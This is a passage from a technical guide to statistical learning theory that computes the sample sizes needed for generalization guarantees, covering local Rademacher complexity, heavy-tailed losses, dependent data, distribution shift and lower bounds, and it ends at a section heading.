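replacing any result above 1 by 1. K₁, K₂ and K₃ are fixed constants, and u is a small number that controls the confidence. The subset is defined by empirical risk up to 2rₖ, because a function with risk at most rₖ can look somewhat worse than that on the sample. After N rounds,

P( R(f̂) ≥ r_N ) ≤ 2N exp(−nu/2)

Each round applies a Talagrand-type inequality twice, once for the deviation and once for the signed average, and each application fails with probability at most exp(−nu/2). To keep the total failure probability over N rounds to δ, we therefore need u = 2 ln(2N/δ)/n. The paper prints the condition as u > (log 2Nδ)/n, which mistakenly multiplies 2N by δ instead of dividing. With four rounds and δ = 0.01, that logarithm is negative, so any positive u would satisfy the printed condition.

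Very few rounds are enough because S(2r) typically shrinks in proportion to √r, so each round roughly takes the square root of the ratio of rₖ to the limit. If the starting value is 10,000 times the limit, the ratio falls to 100, then 10, 3.2 and 1.8. Bartlett and colleagues prove this speed of convergence for a general class of such iterations. Koltchinskii and Panchenko use ⌊log₂ log₂(1/u)⌋ + 1 rounds, which at δ = 0.01 is four rounds for 100,000 examples and five for a million.

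For a class of VC dimension d, we can estimate the limit with Massart's lemma. Under the 0–1 loss, a function with empirical risk at most r has a loss vector of length at most √(nr), instead of √n. The lemma then bounds the complexity of the subset by √(2rd ln(en/d)/n). If we ignore the constants and the terms in u, the iteration stops where this equals r:

r = √( 2rd ln(en/d) / n ), so r = 2d ln(en/d) / n

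The fixed point is of order d ln n / n and is exactly the square of the earlier VC bound on the mean deviation. With 10,000 examples per unit of VC dimension, that bound was 0.045, so the fixed point is 0.002. The constants make the actual guarantee much larger than this.

### Noisy labels

The iteration fails when even the best function g has positive risk. The functions worth considering then have losses that are not close to zero, so their variance doesn't shrink. Bartlett and colleagues look instead at the difference between the loss of f and the loss of g. The mean of this difference is the excess risk of f. They require its variance to be at most a constant times its mean:

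Var( ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(g, z) ) ≤ B ( R(f) − R(g) )

The faster rate comes from this variance condition. When f has excess risk ε, the average difference over n examples has a standard deviation of at most √(Bε/n). To tell f from g, we need this standard deviation to be small compared with ε, so n must be large compared with B/ε. Without the condition, the variance could stay constant as ε shrinks, and n would have to be large compared with 1/ε².

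The local Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the functions whose squared distance from g, or whose variance, is at most r. Bartlett and colleagues bound it by a function ψ(r) that grows no faster than √r. Then ψ(r) = r has exactly one positive solution r*, which replaces the complexity of the whole class in the guarantee. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) calls the solution the critical radius and uses distance instead of squared distance, so the radius corresponds to √r*.

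For linear functions with bounded weights under the squared loss, r* depends on how the inputs are spread over different directions. Let λᵢ be the average squared size of the inputs along their i-th principal direction. Apart from a constant, r* is at most the smallest value over h of

h/n + √( (λₕ₊₁ + λₕ₊₂ + …) / n )

With h = 0, the expression is at most 1/√n for inputs of length at most 1, the same rate as the norm bound used for the running example. But if the λᵢ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and n = 10,000, taking h = 10 reduces it from 0.01 to 0.0013. The first ten directions contribute 0.001, as ten parameters would, and the rest contribute about 0.0003.

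Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version that the learner can compute from the data. It uses distances measured on the sample, and measures them from f̂ because g is unknown. For classification, they show how to bound the local complexity by repeatedly minimising a weighted count of errors, with different random signs each time.

### When 1/ε² becomes 1/ε

One favourable case is a **best risk near zero**. For losses between 0 and 1, with no further assumptions, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most

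c ( √( R(g) r* ) + r* )

with an unspecified constant c. If r* is roughly a/n, where a measures the size of the class, then the required sample size is of order

a ( R(g)/ε² + 1/ε )

For ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 100 when the best risk is 0, 200 when it is 0.01, and 2,100 when it is 0.2. The expression therefore stays small as long as the best risk is not much larger than ε.

When the best risk is high, only something like the variance condition can help. The squared loss satisfies it if F is convex and no prediction error |f(x) − y| exceeds 1. The difference of two squared errors factors as

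(f(x) − g(x)) (f(x) + g(x) − 2y)

The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the variance is at most four times the mean squared distance between f and g. By convexity, this distance is at most the excess risk of f, which gives B = 4. This holds for any amount of label noise that keeps the errors within their bound.

For classification under the 0–1 loss, the condition depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose the best possible classifier, g, is wrong with probability 10% on every input. A classifier that disagrees with g on a share q of the inputs has an excess risk of 0.8q, and the variance of the loss difference is at most q, so B = 1.25. If g were wrong 49% of the time on every input, B would be 50 and the faster rate would require many more examples. Mammen and Tsybakov proved fast rates under weaker conditions, which limit how often the label probabilities are close to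 1/2.

The running example generally satisfies neither condition. Its best risk is rarely small, and the clipped hinge loss lacks the curvature that would guarantee the variance condition, so the required sample size is still of order 1/ε².

Changing the learning method can sometimes remove the need for the variance condition, also called the Bernstein condition. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) proves high-probability bounds for any estimator that satisfies an "offset" condition, which can guide the design of estimators for problems where the variance condition fails.

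### Do the constants cancel the gain?

A faster rate helps at moderate sample sizes only if its constants are not too large. For a class of VC dimension 10 and a perfect fit, the earlier VC calculation requires 99,947 examples to guarantee risk at most 0.05 with 99% confidence. That calculation uses McDiarmid's inequality with an allowed deviation of 0.05 and no localisation.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko's proof gives explicit constants. They depend on two parameters, γ and γ′, that we are free to choose:

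K₁ = 2(1 + γ)/(1 − γ′)

K₂ = √5.4 K₁ + 2

K₃ = K₁ (1.75 + 21.6/γ′) + 1.75 + 16/γ

Suppose, very optimistically, that there is no correlation with the random signs, so S(2r) is zero in every round. Even with the best choice of γ and γ′, the iteration can't go below about 568u. With four rounds, u is 13.4/n, so a risk of 0.05 requires about 152,000 examples. If S(2r) is as large as Massart's lemma allows on average, the requirement is about 390,000. The objection is therefore correct in this example, because the constants more than cancel the gain. The local bound needs fewer examples than the global one only when the target risk is below about 0.015, where both require more than a million.

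But the fault lies with this proof, not with fast rates in general. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, study an older method due to Vapnik, which divides each function's deviation by the square root of its risk. Their symmetrisation lemma for the 0–1 loss compares the real sample with a second one and costs a factor of 4 in probability. We can then insert random signs and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each label pattern on the two samples together. Functions with few errors have small signed sums, and the division compensates for exactly this, so every pattern obeys the same bound:

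P( sup (R(f) − R̂(f)) / √R(f) > s ) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−ns²/4)

where Π is the growth function. If the training error is zero, the ratio is simply √R(f̂). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) ≤ 4 ( ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ) ) / n

Bounding Π(2n) by the Sauer–Shelah lemma and iterating as before gives 7,085 examples.

| Method (d = 10, risk at most 0.05, δ = 0.01) | Examples required |
|---|---|
| VC bound with McDiarmid's inequality | 99,947 |
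| Koltchinskii and Panchenko, complexity term set to zero | about 152,000 |
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko, with Massart's lemma | about 390,000 |
| Relative deviation | 7,085 |

The relative deviation bound requires one fourteenth of the global figure. It also covers imperfect fits. Writing A for (ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n, we can rearrange the inequality to get

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2√( R̂(f) A ) + 4A

At n = 7,085, the last term is 0.05. A training error of 0.02 adds a middle term of 0.032, so much of the advantage remains when the training error is low.

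According to Cortes and colleagues, earlier proofs of such bounds were incomplete because they relied on an unproved claim that a binomial variable reaches its mean with probability above 1/4 unless successes are very rare. Greenberg and Mohri first proved this in full in 2013. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) extends the approach to margin losses and states a version in terms of Rademacher complexity.

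In the noisy case, the constants in Bartlett and colleagues' general theorem are also large. For the squared loss with errors of at most 1, it bounds the excess risk by

705 r* + 49 ln(1/δ)/n

In linear regression with ten features, r* is at most 10/n, so the first term alone requires 141,000 examples for an excess risk of 0.05. Bartlett and colleagues explain that the constant 705 comes from a shortcut in the proof. The loss class is not "star-shaped", meaning it does not contain the scaled-down versions of its members. If the class were star-shaped, 7 would replace 705, and the first term would require only 1,400 examples. They expect that more work could give much better constants.

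The same problem arises in recent work on language models. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) studies fine-tuning that trains only a low-rank change to a model's weight matrices. It gives both a global complexity bound and a local fixed point with explicit constants. If we set its scale constants to 1 and ignore differences in the logarithms, the fixed point is four times the square of the global bound, so it is smaller only when the global bound is already below 1/4. For rank 8 and dimension 1,000, this requires about 1.3 billion examples.

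A planner can calculate both kinds of bound and use the smaller one. *The Local Rademacher Complexity of Lp-Norm Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) does this for methods that combine several similarity measures, and works out when the local bound is better. A planner who chooses the smaller bound in advance, from the formulas alone, does not need to divide δ between them.

### Estimating variance and complexity from the sample

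The variance is usually unknown, but the sample can supply it. For a single function fixed in advance, the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, uses the sample variance V of its losses. Seldin gives it in this form for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

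At n = 5,000, V = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the two added terms total 0.007, a third of what Hoeffding's inequality gives. Gao and Zhou later showed that n can replace n − 1 when n is at least 5.

Maurer and Pontil extend the inequality to whole classes whose growth function is polynomial in n. They also propose a learning method that minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty for high sample variance. To see why this can help, suppose one function always has loss 1/2, while another has loss 0 or 1 with a mean of 1/2 + 1/(2√n). Empirical risk minimisation picks the second, worse function about 16% of the time, so its mean excess risk is about 0.08/√n. With a large enough variance penalty, the proposed method nearly always picks the first. Maurer and Pontil show that in some problems the excess risk is of order 1/n for their method and 1/√n for empirical risk minimisation.

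A related improvement applies to every bounded loss, with no condition on variance or error. It uses the fact that the empirical Rademacher complexity is one of the self-bounding functions mentioned earlier. Bartlett and colleagues quote the resulting inequality, by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart. With R for the expected complexity, as before, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

R ≤ Rad(ℓ∘F; S) + √( b R ln(1/δ) / n )

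McDiarmid's inequality has 1/2 where this inequality has R/b. As an example, let the empirical complexity be 0.014, with n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01. If we use half of δ for this inequality and half for McDiarmid's inequality for D₊, the total allowance in the data-dependent bound is 0.032, compared with 0.064 in the earlier version, which has a factor of 3.

*Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (Maillard and Saumard, 2026) extends self-bounding to random weights that add up to zero. One such scheme gives weight +1 to a random half of the examples and −1 to the other half, which amounts to averaging the maximum discrepancy over random splits. For functions between −1 and 1, the error term is √(12 G ln(1/δ)/n), where G is the mean of the resulting complexity. This is about 2.4 times as large as the error term for independent random signs,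 which has a 2 in place of the 12.

For a single random split, Maillard and Saumard also bound the deviation from the average over all splits. With V for the largest sample variance in the class, their bound is

9 min(2√V, 1) √( ln(1/δ) / n )

If the signs were independent, McDiarmid's inequality would give √2 in place of 9 min(2√V, 1), so the new bound is smaller only when V is below about 0.006. Its main advantage is that it covers dependent weights, to which McDiarmid's inequality does not directly apply.

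For the squared loss over convex classes, Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, state a sample size that separates complexity from confidence:

n ≥ n₀(ε) + c (s²/ε + 1) ln(2/δ)

Here n₀(ε) is the sample size at which the local complexities fall to the level that ε requires, and s² is an upper bound on the risk of the best function. The confidence term grows as 1/ε even with noisy labels. The guarantee holds for a special procedure, not for empirical risk minimisation, which can do much worse when large errors are common. If the learner roughly knows the distances between functions, Bartl and Mendelson's main result replaces the local Rademacher complexities with those of a limiting Gaussian process, which are often smaller and easier to calculate. They don't give numerical values for the constants, so the formula shows how the sample size grows but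 can't be used to calculate it.

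## Checking the assumptions, and what to do when they fail

We derived the sample sizes so far by assuming that the losses lie in an interval of known length, that the examples are independent, that we chose the function class without using the sample, and that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Each assumption enters the proof at a particular step. When one fails, we can often replace that step and keep the rest, though we usually need a larger sample.

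### Losses without an upper limit

If the noise is normally distributed, the absolute error of a prediction is unbounded, so the constant b/n in McDiarmid's inequality is infinite. Symmetrisation does not require a bounded loss, and E D₊ ≤ 2R still holds as long as R is finite. For example, R is at most 1/√n for linear functions with weights of length at most 1, a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, and inputs whose average squared length is at most 1, however long individual inputs are.

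If one example supplies a large share of the sum of squared losses, and this share does not shrink as the sample grows, the variance is probably infinite. A sample without large losses is weaker evidence that the mean squared loss is small, because it can miss rare ones. For example, a loss of 1,000 that occurs once in 100,000 cases adds 10 to the mean squared loss, but about 90% of samples of size 10,000 contain no such case. We can therefore use a sample to refute an assumed limit on the distribution's mean squared loss, but not to confirm it.

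**Clipping.** The simplest repair is to replace every loss above some level b by b. Clipped non-negative losses have range b, and by the contraction inequality their complexity is no larger than before. But the clipped risk is lower than the true risk. Let M₂ be the largest mean squared loss of any function in F. Since ℓ − b never exceeds ℓ²/(4b), clipping lowers the risk by at most M₂/(4b). So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in F,

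R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2R + b√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) + M₂/(4b)

Raising b reduces the bias but increases the allowance for an unlucky sample. The best b makes the two terms equal, and their sum then shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

**Light tails.** If large losses are possible but extremely rare, we can keep the loss and replace the range. Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, takes two independent examples, gives the distance between them a random sign, and asks how quickly the tails of this variable fall. The sub-Gaussian diameter Δ is the smallest σ for which its exponential moment at every λ is at most exp(σ²λ²/2). If every loss changes by at most L times the distance between two examples, his theorem gives

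P( D₊ ≥ E D₊ + s ) ≤ exp( −ns² / (2L²Δ²) )

This is McDiarmid's inequality with 2LΔ in place of b. A single standard normal measurement has infinite range, but its Δ is √2, so with L = 1 the value that replaces b is about 2.83. For k independent standard normal measurements and the usual Euclidean distance, Δ is at least √(2k), so the confidence part of the sample size grows at least in proportion to k.

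Exponential and chi-squared variables have heavier, "sub-exponential" tails. Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, cover these and derive a Rademacher bound for Lipschitz losses on unbounded data. Its constant of 16e, about 43.5, makes it a poor tool for planning sample sizes. For inputs of length 1 and L = 1, reducing the confidence term to 0.05 at δ = 0.01 would take 3.5 million examples. Applying their basic inequality directly to D₊ takes about 219,000, and McDiarmid's inequality with a range of 2 takes 3,685. Birrell (2026), in *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality*, also notes that the classical constants are better whenever the differences have a uniform bound. His version is for image generators and similar models that learn to remove noise. Their training combines each example with many random noise vectors, and the effect of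 changing the noise can vary with the example and have no uniform bound.

**Heavy tails.** For non-negative losses, a result from October 2026 needs neither clipping nor light tails. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, assume only that the mean of ℓᵖ is at most M_p for every function in the class, for some p above 1 and at most 2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

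D₊ ≤ 2R + M_p^(1/p) ( p ln(1/δ) / ((p − 1)n) )^((p−1)/p)

The inequality works because D₊ measures how far the sample understates a risk, so replacing an example can raise D₊ by at most 1/n times the loss on the removed example. This loss is evaluated at the function with the largest gap when that example is left out. Since this function does not depend on the example, we need only the moments of each function's loss, not the moments of the largest loss over the class.

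At p = 2 the added term is √(2M₂ ln(1/δ)/n), the same as McDiarmid's inequality gives for a range of 2√M₂. The new bound is therefore better even for losses between 0 and b if M₂ is below b²/4. The table compares the options for unbounded losses with C = 1, M₂ = 1, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Method | Examples required |
|---|---|
| Clipping with McDiarmid's inequality | about 469,000 |
| Clipping with Bousquet's inequality | about 23,300 |
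| Eshima and colleagues, no clipping | 10,140 |

The second row shows that much of the sample size in the first row comes from using McDiarmid's inequality, which depends on the clipping level even though clipped losses rarely come near it. With infinite variance, the required sample size depends strongly on p. If only M₁.₅ is finite and equal to 1, reducing the confidence term alone to 0.05 takes about 110,500 examples, and halving the allowed deviation multiplies that number by eight.

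The sample can also make the opposite error and overstate a risk, and a single huge loss can produce an error of any size. To bound excess risk, we need the sample not to overstate the risk of the best function g by much. If we know only that the variance is at most 1, we need 80,000 examples for Chebyshev's inequality to guarantee that this error is below 0.05 with probability 99.5%. The bound of Eshima and colleagues needs only 11,048 to control D₊ over the whole class at the same level.

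High confidence can also require many more examples when tails are heavy. Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments*, bound the gap between the risk and the empirical risk of a trained model when only p moments are finite, for p of at least 2. Their bound has the usual √ln(1/δ) term and another that grows as δ^(−1/p). At p = 2, reducing the failure probability tenfold can therefore require ten times as many examples. In their simulations of ridge regression with heavy-tailed noise, the tails likewise look Gaussian for moderate errors and then fall only polynomially.

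The remedy is to replace the plain average with median-of-means, which splits the sample into batches, averages the losses in each, and takes the median of these averages. One huge loss can then spoil only one batch. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) proves a sample size at which this method estimates the mean losses accurately for a whole class at once, again assuming a finite p-th moment for p between 1 and 2. The learner then has to minimise the median-of-means estimate, because the guarantee does not apply to an ordinary empirical risk minimiser.

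### Large changes that almost never happen

Sometimes a statistic has small bounded differences on nearly all samples, the good ones, but large differences on the rest. Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, points out that conditioning on the good samples and then applying McDiarmid's inequality generally fails, because conditioning makes the examples dependent. For example, if the good samples are those whose average squared input length is at most 2, one long input means that the others must be shorter.

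Let p now be the probability of a bad sample, m the mean of Φ over good samples, and c̄ the sum of the constants cᵢ. Combes proves that

P( Φ − m ≥ s ) ≤ p + exp( −2(s − pc̄)² / Σᵢ cᵢ² ), provided that s > pc̄

The proof constructs a second function whose value at any sample x is the minimum, over good samples y, of Φ(y) plus the sum of the constants cᵢ for the positions where x and y differ. This function agrees with Φ on good samples and has bounded differences everywhere, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it. Its mean exceeds m by at most pc̄, which explains the shift in the exponent.

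With n = 10,000, cᵢ = 1/n and p = 0.001, the allowance at 99% confidence rises only from 0.0152 to 0.0163. But if p is 0.01 or more, no allowance gives 99% confidence. The two-sided form in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) is stricter and requires the failure probability to exceed 2p.

The theorem also replaces the ordinary mean with the mean over good samples, and the two can differ greatly. Combes gives the example of n fair coin tosses and a function that is 2ⁿ if every toss is tails and 0 otherwise. The function has mean 1 but is almost always 0.

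For D₊, rare large differences come from rare large losses. If each example has probability q of producing a loss above b for some function in the class, a sample is bad with probability about nq. To keep this below 0.005 at n = 5,000, q has to be at most one in a million. If the largest loss is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, b = 4.9 is enough. If its probability of exceeding b is 1/b³, we need b = 100, and the allowance for an unlucky sample is then above 2, so heavy-tailed losses need the moment bound instead. Combes's theorem is more useful for other statistics, such as the output of a training algorithm that is stable on all but a few samples.

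### Dependent examples

Both parts of the calculation fail when the examples are dependent, because independence is needed to exchange examples in symmetrisation and to bound each increment in McDiarmid's inequality. Most dependence shows up as correlation between the losses of neighbouring examples, but uncorrelated losses can still be dependent.

If data come in independent groups, we can treat each group as one example and average the loss over its members. Suppose 5,000 images come from 50 independently chosen patients, with 100 images each. The average loss for each patient still has range b, so the proofs apply without change, with a sample size of 50.

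A time series has no such groups, but distant observations may be nearly independent. The mixing coefficient β(*a*) measures how much the past still matters *a* steps later. It is the average, over possible pasts, of the largest change each past causes in the probability of any event at least *a* steps ahead. It is zero for independent data.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, use these coefficients to prove a Rademacher bound for stationary series, whose distribution does not change over time. They cut the sample into 2k consecutive blocks of length a, so that n = 2ak, and separate the odd blocks from the even ones. Two neighbouring odd blocks have a whole block between them. Treating the k odd blocks as independent therefore changes the probability of any event by at most (k − 1)β(a), and the same holds for the even blocks. If D₊ is above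 t on the whole sample, it is above t on one of the two halves. Within a half, each block plays the part of one example, and both symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality apply. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D₊ ≤ 2Rₖ + b√( ln(2/δ′) / (2k) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(k − 1)β(a)

Here Rₖ is the Rademacher complexity at k independent examples, and δ′ must be positive. The **effective sample size** is k = n/(2a).

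Suppose the data come from a process that switches between two regimes with probability 1/20 at each step, and that examples are otherwise independent. Then β(a) is at most 0.9^a. For Markov chains in general, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) obtains such rates from the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. We keep C = 1, b = 1, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and reserve half of δ to account for the dependence between examples.

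1. With δ′ = 0.005, the closed form gives (3.731/0.05)², so we need k = 5,568 blocks.
2. The dependence may use up 0.005, so 2 × 5,567 × 0.9^a must be at most 0.005, which requires a = 139.
3. The sample size is 2 × 139 × 5,568, or about 1.55 million, compared with 4,949 for independent data.

Much of this increase may be unnecessary. If the correlation between losses j steps apart is ρʲ, the average of n losses varies about as much as an average of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, this divides n by 19, so about 94,000 examples would match 4,949 independent ones. That figure describes only the variance of one average, so it is not a guarantee.

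Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, report a similar difference for networks that predict the next value of a series from the last 32. They keep one example, called an anchor, per block. At ρ = 0.8, about 18,000 examples yield only 230 anchors, while the correlation formula gives 2,000. Part of the loss comes from overlapping windows, without which there would be about 390 anchors. The gap they choose keeps the mixing coefficient below 1/18,000, so treating 230 anchors as independent can add up to 1.3 percentage points to the failure probability. This is more than the 1% allowed at 99% confidence, so that level requires a gap a few steps longer.

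In the experiments, stronger dependence sometimes went with a smaller gap between training and test error among series of equal effective size, but with a larger gap among series of equal length. The gaps also shrank much faster than the worst-case bound predicts.

The weak point of every blocking calculation is the mixing coefficient β(a). *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) notes that we can learn the blocked complexity from the data but not the mixing coefficients. In *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications*, Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that people choose these coefficients largely by what seems plausible, and try to make the result depend on them less. They bound the error of an average of vectors by a main term that uses the variance of the block averages and a second term of order a/n. The main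 term is proportional to the square root of the product of a and that variance. For observations of variance 1 with correlation 0.9ʲ and a = 139, the product is about 18, compared with 139 in the worst case, so the sample size that the main term requires falls by a factor of nearly eight.

Blocking is also used for language models. *TeamTR* (2026), on fine-tuning several models that work together, suggests keeping only groups of prompts that are far enough apart and using the number kept as n in Hoeffding's inequality. When all pairs of observations influence each other only weakly, *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) proves that fewer samples suffice than such thinning would require.

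### A class chosen with the help of the sample

The bound applies McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrisation to a supremum over a fixed class F. If the learner picks F after looking at the data, F is itself random, and the worst-case deviation over F can exceed the bound with probability much greater than δ. A reviewer can't detect this from the data and has to ask which features, architectures and weight limits people tried, and when.

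Suppose a learner tries 20 classes on the same sample, each with a bound that fails with probability 1%, and reports the class with the best bound. If the failures are independent, at least one bound fails with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, and choosing the best bound may favour a class whose bound failed. The chance of failure is smaller when the bounds are loose. For a coin-tossing rule and 922 examples, the true chance of a training error below 0.45 was about 0.1%, so the chance that at least one of 20 such rules has an error that low is about 2%, still twice the stated 1%.

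A union bound restores the confidence if the learner lists the candidate classes in advance. Each class gets δ/20, which raises the sample size in the running example from 4,949 to 6,240. Alternatively, the learner can use 1,000 examples to choose among the classes and then train on 4,949 fresh ones, for a total of 5,949. The second method needs no list, and the learner can base any decision on the first 1,000 examples.

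The weight limit C must be chosen before seeing the data, which is easy to overlook. If training without a limit produces a weight vector of length 3, inserting C = 3 into the closed form gives 22,605 examples, but that limit came from the data. We can repair this by fixing a list of limits in advance and giving the j-th a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)), as for the planned looks at a growing sample. With the limits 1, 2, 4 and so on, we have to use 4, the third on the list, and need about 39,100 examples. If the limits start at 1 and each is 10% above the last, we use 3.14, the thirteenth, and need about 28,800. The finer list is better because the smaller failure probability enters the bound only through a logarithm, while rounding up the length increases C directly.

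The 922 test examples that are enough to check one finished model are no longer enough once their results influence the next model. If a team fixes 20 models before testing any of them, 1,521 test examples ensure with 99% confidence that no model's risk exceeds its test error by more than 0.05. But if each result affects the next design, the count must also include the models the team would have built had the results been different.

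Suppose the team follows a fixed procedure and learns only whether each model passes a threshold. There is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on, for about a million in all. A union bound over these requires 3,694 examples. If the team instead sees the test error rounded to a whole percentage, each result has 101 possible values, and the union bound requires 18,461 examples. If the team reserves fresh examples for the final model alone, it needs only 922 of them and no union bound.

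### Training on one distribution, use on another

Let P be the distribution that produced the sample and Q the distribution of the cases on which people use the model. The second sample in symmetrisation comes from P, so the R(f) in every bound is the risk under P. Everything the guarantee promised about P remains true. It does not cover the model's risk under Q, nor whether the model is close to the best function in the class for Q. Writing the two risks with subscripts,

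R_Q(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + D₊ + ( R_Q(f̂) − R_P(f̂) )

and the last difference does not shrink as n grows.

We can bound the difference between a function's risks under P and Q only by assuming a limit on how far apart P and Q are. The total variation distance V is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For losses with range b, the two risks of any function differ by at most bV. In the running example, V = 0.03 leaves only 0.02 of the allowed deviation of 0.05 for D₊, and the sample size rises from 4,949 to 30,931. If V is 0.05 or more, no sample size is enough. For the excess risk, the bound on the shift's effect doubles to 2bV, because the shift can make f̂ worse and another function better.

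We can look for a shift by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. On a balanced mixture of both, no classifier's accuracy can exceed (1 + V)/2, so a true accuracy of 60% shows that V is at least 0.2. The risk may still be unchanged if the inputs differ only in ways that don't affect the model's predictions. The classifier also cannot detect that the same inputs now have different labels. For that, we need labelled examples from Q.

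The bound only requires a limit on the largest difference between the two risks over the class F, which can be much smaller than bV. This kind of difference, called a "discrepancy", also appears in bounds for time series whose distribution drifts, and Kuznetsov and Mohri (2017) extend those bounds to unbounded losses.

**Reweighting.** If only the distribution of inputs changes, we can multiply each loss by the ratio of the input's probability under Q to its probability under P. The mean weighted loss under P then equals the mean loss under Q, so the guarantee applies to Q if the learner minimises the average weighted loss. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the training data but half of the cases in use. Its examples get weight 5 and all others get weight 5/9. The weighted losses have a range of 5, and the mean squared weight is 2.78, which raises the complexity constant of the running example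 from 1 to 1.67. With McDiarmid's inequality, we then need about 47,700 examples. The moment bound of Eshima and colleagues reduces this to about 28,200, because few examples have the large weight.

The weights are often unknown. Kernel mean matching estimates them by matching the weighted averages of many features over the training inputs to their averages over the new inputs. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) analyses this method for dependent data, using different effective sample sizes in different parts of the argument. The calculation with known weights leaves out the error from estimating the weights. Where Q produces inputs that P never does, no weight exists, and the only way to learn about the risk there is to collect labels for such inputs.

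## How far the computed number lies from the number needed

The sample sizes calculated so far are sufficient, but the calculation doesn't rule out that a tenth as many examples would be enough. To prove that a number is necessary, we must show that for every learning method there is a distribution on which it fails too often with fewer examples. Such a lower bound concerns the worst distribution, so a particular problem may need fewer examples than the bound.

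For a class of VC dimension d, upper and lower bounds agree on the order of the answer. With ε for the target excess risk, the best possible learner needs a number of examples of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² in general, and

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε when some function in F has zero error.

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, list both orders as settled but leave out constant factors, which affect the gap between the computed and needed sample sizes more than anything else does.

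### Why no learner can manage with fewer

The simplest lower bound, given in lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, is that d/2 examples are not enough to guarantee an error of at most 1/8 with confidence 7/8. Suppose F can produce every labelling of d equally likely inputs, and we choose the true labelling by tossing a coin for each input. With d/2 examples, the learner's mean error is at least 1/4, as in the birthday example, so at least one labelling gives a mean error of 1/4 or more. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, for that labelling it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which is more than the 1/8 chance of failure that confidence 7/8 allows.

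To get a bound that grows as 1/ε, we give one input most of the probability and spread only 8ε over the others, which then take a long time to appear. IISc's *Lecture-14* states the result: for every learner, some distribution and target function lead to a risk above (d − 1)/(32n) with probability at least 1/100. High confidence has a cost of its own, because a sample misses an input of probability ε with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines the two requirements for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100:

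n ≥ max( (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) )

For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first term is 5.6 and the second is 87.5, so every learner needs at least 88 examples.

Noisy labels make learning harder even on inputs the learner has seen. *Lecture 24* sketches the standard proof, which attaches a biased coin to each of the d inputs. One label has probability (1 + β)/2 and the other (1 − β)/2, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Choosing the wrong label on one input costs β/d in excess risk. Each input appears about n/d times, and no method beats a majority vote over its observed labels. With z = β√(n/d), the vote is wrong with probability about Φ(−z), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The mean excess risk is therefore about

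β Φ(−z) = √(d/n) · z Φ(−z)

The worst case is an intermediate bias, at z of about 0.75, because a large bias is easy to detect and a small one adds little error. The mean excess error there is about 0.17√(d/n). *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2016) proves that this is the exact limit as n/d grows, so no class of VC dimension d allows a better guarantee on the mean.

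One textbook states a lower bound that amounts to 8d/ε² examples, but this is an error, because its proof supports only d/(512ε²). For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the printed bound is 32,000 examples, while the bound supported by the proof is about 8.

Even for a single coin with a bias just above 0.05, 99% confidence requires n to be about 2,160, because with fewer examples the majority vote is wrong more than 1% of the time. Setting 0.17√(d/n) equal to 0.05 gives the sample size required by the dimension, which is only about 12 examples per unit of d. This exceeds the sample size required for confidence once d passes a value near 190.

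### The constants

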